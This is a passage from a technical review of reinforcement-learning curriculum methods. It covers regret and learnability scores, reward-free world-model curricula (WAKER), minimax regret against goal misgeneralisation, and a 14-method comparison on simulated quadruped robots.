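Learnability also has a weakness as a detector of over-specialised models. If an agent always goes to the red door, its success rate is zero in every room where only the other door opens, so SFL treats these rooms as impossible. Some randomness in the agent's choices would help, as would the half of the training levels that are chosen at random. Even so, an agent that succeeds in one attempt in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, which would give the level a score of zero.

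### Choosing environments without a task

These scores all depend on the task's reward. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, choose environments for an agent that doesn't yet know its task. Their argument starts from the fact that a policy trained inside an accurate world model will also work outside it. They prove that, for any task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

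regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × (the world model's error in that environment)

The error is how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones along the path of a policy that seeks out the model's worst predictions. To limit regret on every future task, the agent should therefore reduce its model's largest error across all environments. The proof assumes that the model's internal representation captures everything relevant and that the agent can find the best policy within the model.

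The inequality is more useful as a guide to direction than as a numerical bound. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600, while the maximum return is only 100, so the bound is informative only if the error is below about 0.0025.

The agent can't measure this error directly, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Their method, WAKER, uses ensemble disagreement instead:

1. The agent explores an environment and adds the experience to its training data.
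2. Starting from situations it met there, it imagines what would happen next.
3. The variance between several models' predictions, averaged over these imagined steps, is the estimated error for that environment.
4. For the next episode, it picks an environment at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise it picks environment θ with a probability proportional to exp(error_θ / η), with the errors first put on a common scale.

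The temperature η sets how strongly the agent favours environments with large errors. Suppose three environments have scaled errors of 1, 0 and −1. When the agent chooses by error instead of at random, it picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time if η is 1. If η is 0.5, it picks the first 87% of the time.

A second version, WAKER-R, favours environments where the estimated error is falling fastest, much as learning progress does. The experimenters compared both with random choice in tasks where a robot pushes coloured blocks into place or a simulated body moves over uneven ground. The first three rows give the average of the worst 10 out of 100 runs, and the last two give average performance in environments beyond the training range:

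| Test | Random choice | Falling error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.397 | 0.643 | 0.711 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.665 | 0.815 | 0.894 |
| Running on uneven ground | 279.9 | 303.0 | 312.6 |
| One block more than in training | 0.329 | 0.479 | 0.530 |
| Steeper ground than in training | 602.8 | 647.7 | 660.2 |

The world models' actual prediction errors on their worst 10% of trajectories were also lower than with random choice, which supports the explanation. Choosing the hardest environment didn't work. An agent that trained only in the most complex block-pushing environment scored 0.240 at sorting, well below the score with random choice.

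This is some of the best evidence that an internal signal can produce a less specialised world model, but the signal has to be combined with good exploration. When Rigter and colleagues replaced the exploration policy with random actions, the sorting score fell to about 0.01 or less, no matter how the agent chose its environments.

### When exceptions are rare

Regret should be especially useful if a few training levels break a misleading rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going there nearly always works.

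Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the levels, and a policy that heads for the corner fails in all of them. Its average return is only 0.01 below the maximum, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may end with this policy. A regret-maximising teacher could train the mouse only on those levels, where the policy's regret is 1. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the same levels. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can see everything relevant about the level.

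They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of exceptions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With random sampling, the agents needed a share of about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the world with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. ACCEL did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, but only when a separate program solved each maze to calculate the true best return.

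Without that program, the researchers estimated regret as the highest return so far minus the current policy's average return. This worked badly in a world of keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely does well in those few by luck, so their highest return so far was too low and their regret seemed small. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling. The estimate fails when the agent has never yet behaved correctly, which is the case that matters most.

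### Fourteen methods on five robots

Mazes are a forgiving test, and most of these methods come from mazes and other simple worlds. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with the same learning algorithm throughout. They tested each robot on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and on stairs, slopes, trenches and other regular terrain that no method had used in training. These are some of the success rates for one robot, Barkour:

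| How the method chose terrain | Random terrain | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| At random, full range | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| At random, easy terrain only | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR with the learnability score | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL with learning progress | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| PAIRED | 23.0% | 27.1% |

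On random terrain, training on easy levels produced nearly all of the improvement without using any signal, partly because the test terrain was itself fairly easy. On the held-out terrain, agents that trained only on easy levels fell far behind, and those that used learnability did best. Testing only on familiar kinds of level would have hidden this difference.

No method was among the best on every robot and every test. Moving each robot up or down a scale of difficulty, which engineers already do in practice, was among the best most often. For Spot, another of the robots, all 14 methods came within 3.8 percentage points of each other on random terrain. Attempts to repair PAIRED also had uneven results. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED performed as well as replay methods in mazes, car racing and a two-legged walker after adding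 more random variation and having the students copy each other. In the robot comparison, a version with copying in both directions solved 23.2% of the held-out terrain with Spot, the best result for that robot, but only 0.1% with a robot called Go2.

Such instability may arise partly because, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out, the levels determine what the student learns and the student's behaviour determines which levels come next, so the learning problem keeps changing.

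### Levels nobody supplies

All these signals rank the levels that a designer or generator can produce. In the coloured-door training mazes of Hüyük and colleagues, an agent that relied on colour and one that had learned the door's position would both have zero regret and zero learnability. The signals can show that an agent is over-specialised to some members of a family of environments, but not that it is over-specialised to the family as a whole.

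Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this case, in which no training level broke the rule. PLR had no exceptions to replay, and ACCEL didn't help when its edits left the rule intact. When the edits could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even though it started with no exceptions. The designer didn't have to know that the corner was the problem, but did have to let the program change the cheese's position.

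*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) widens what a teacher can change by having it choose the task together with the level. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) gives the teacher a summary of what the student can do and trains the teacher partly on synthetic data, so that it needs fewer trials with the student. The teacher still chooses from the settings that the designer has made adjustable.

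A generator must also apply the correct rule to new levels. If it moves the red door to the right-hand side, it must specify which door opens. This is easy for a maze with cheese, since the designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese wherever it is. For the two-door rooms, the correct rule depends on whether the agent will face the colour world or the position world. If the generator uses the wrong rule, the teacher will find high regret in the new rooms and so use them to train the agent to open the wrong door.
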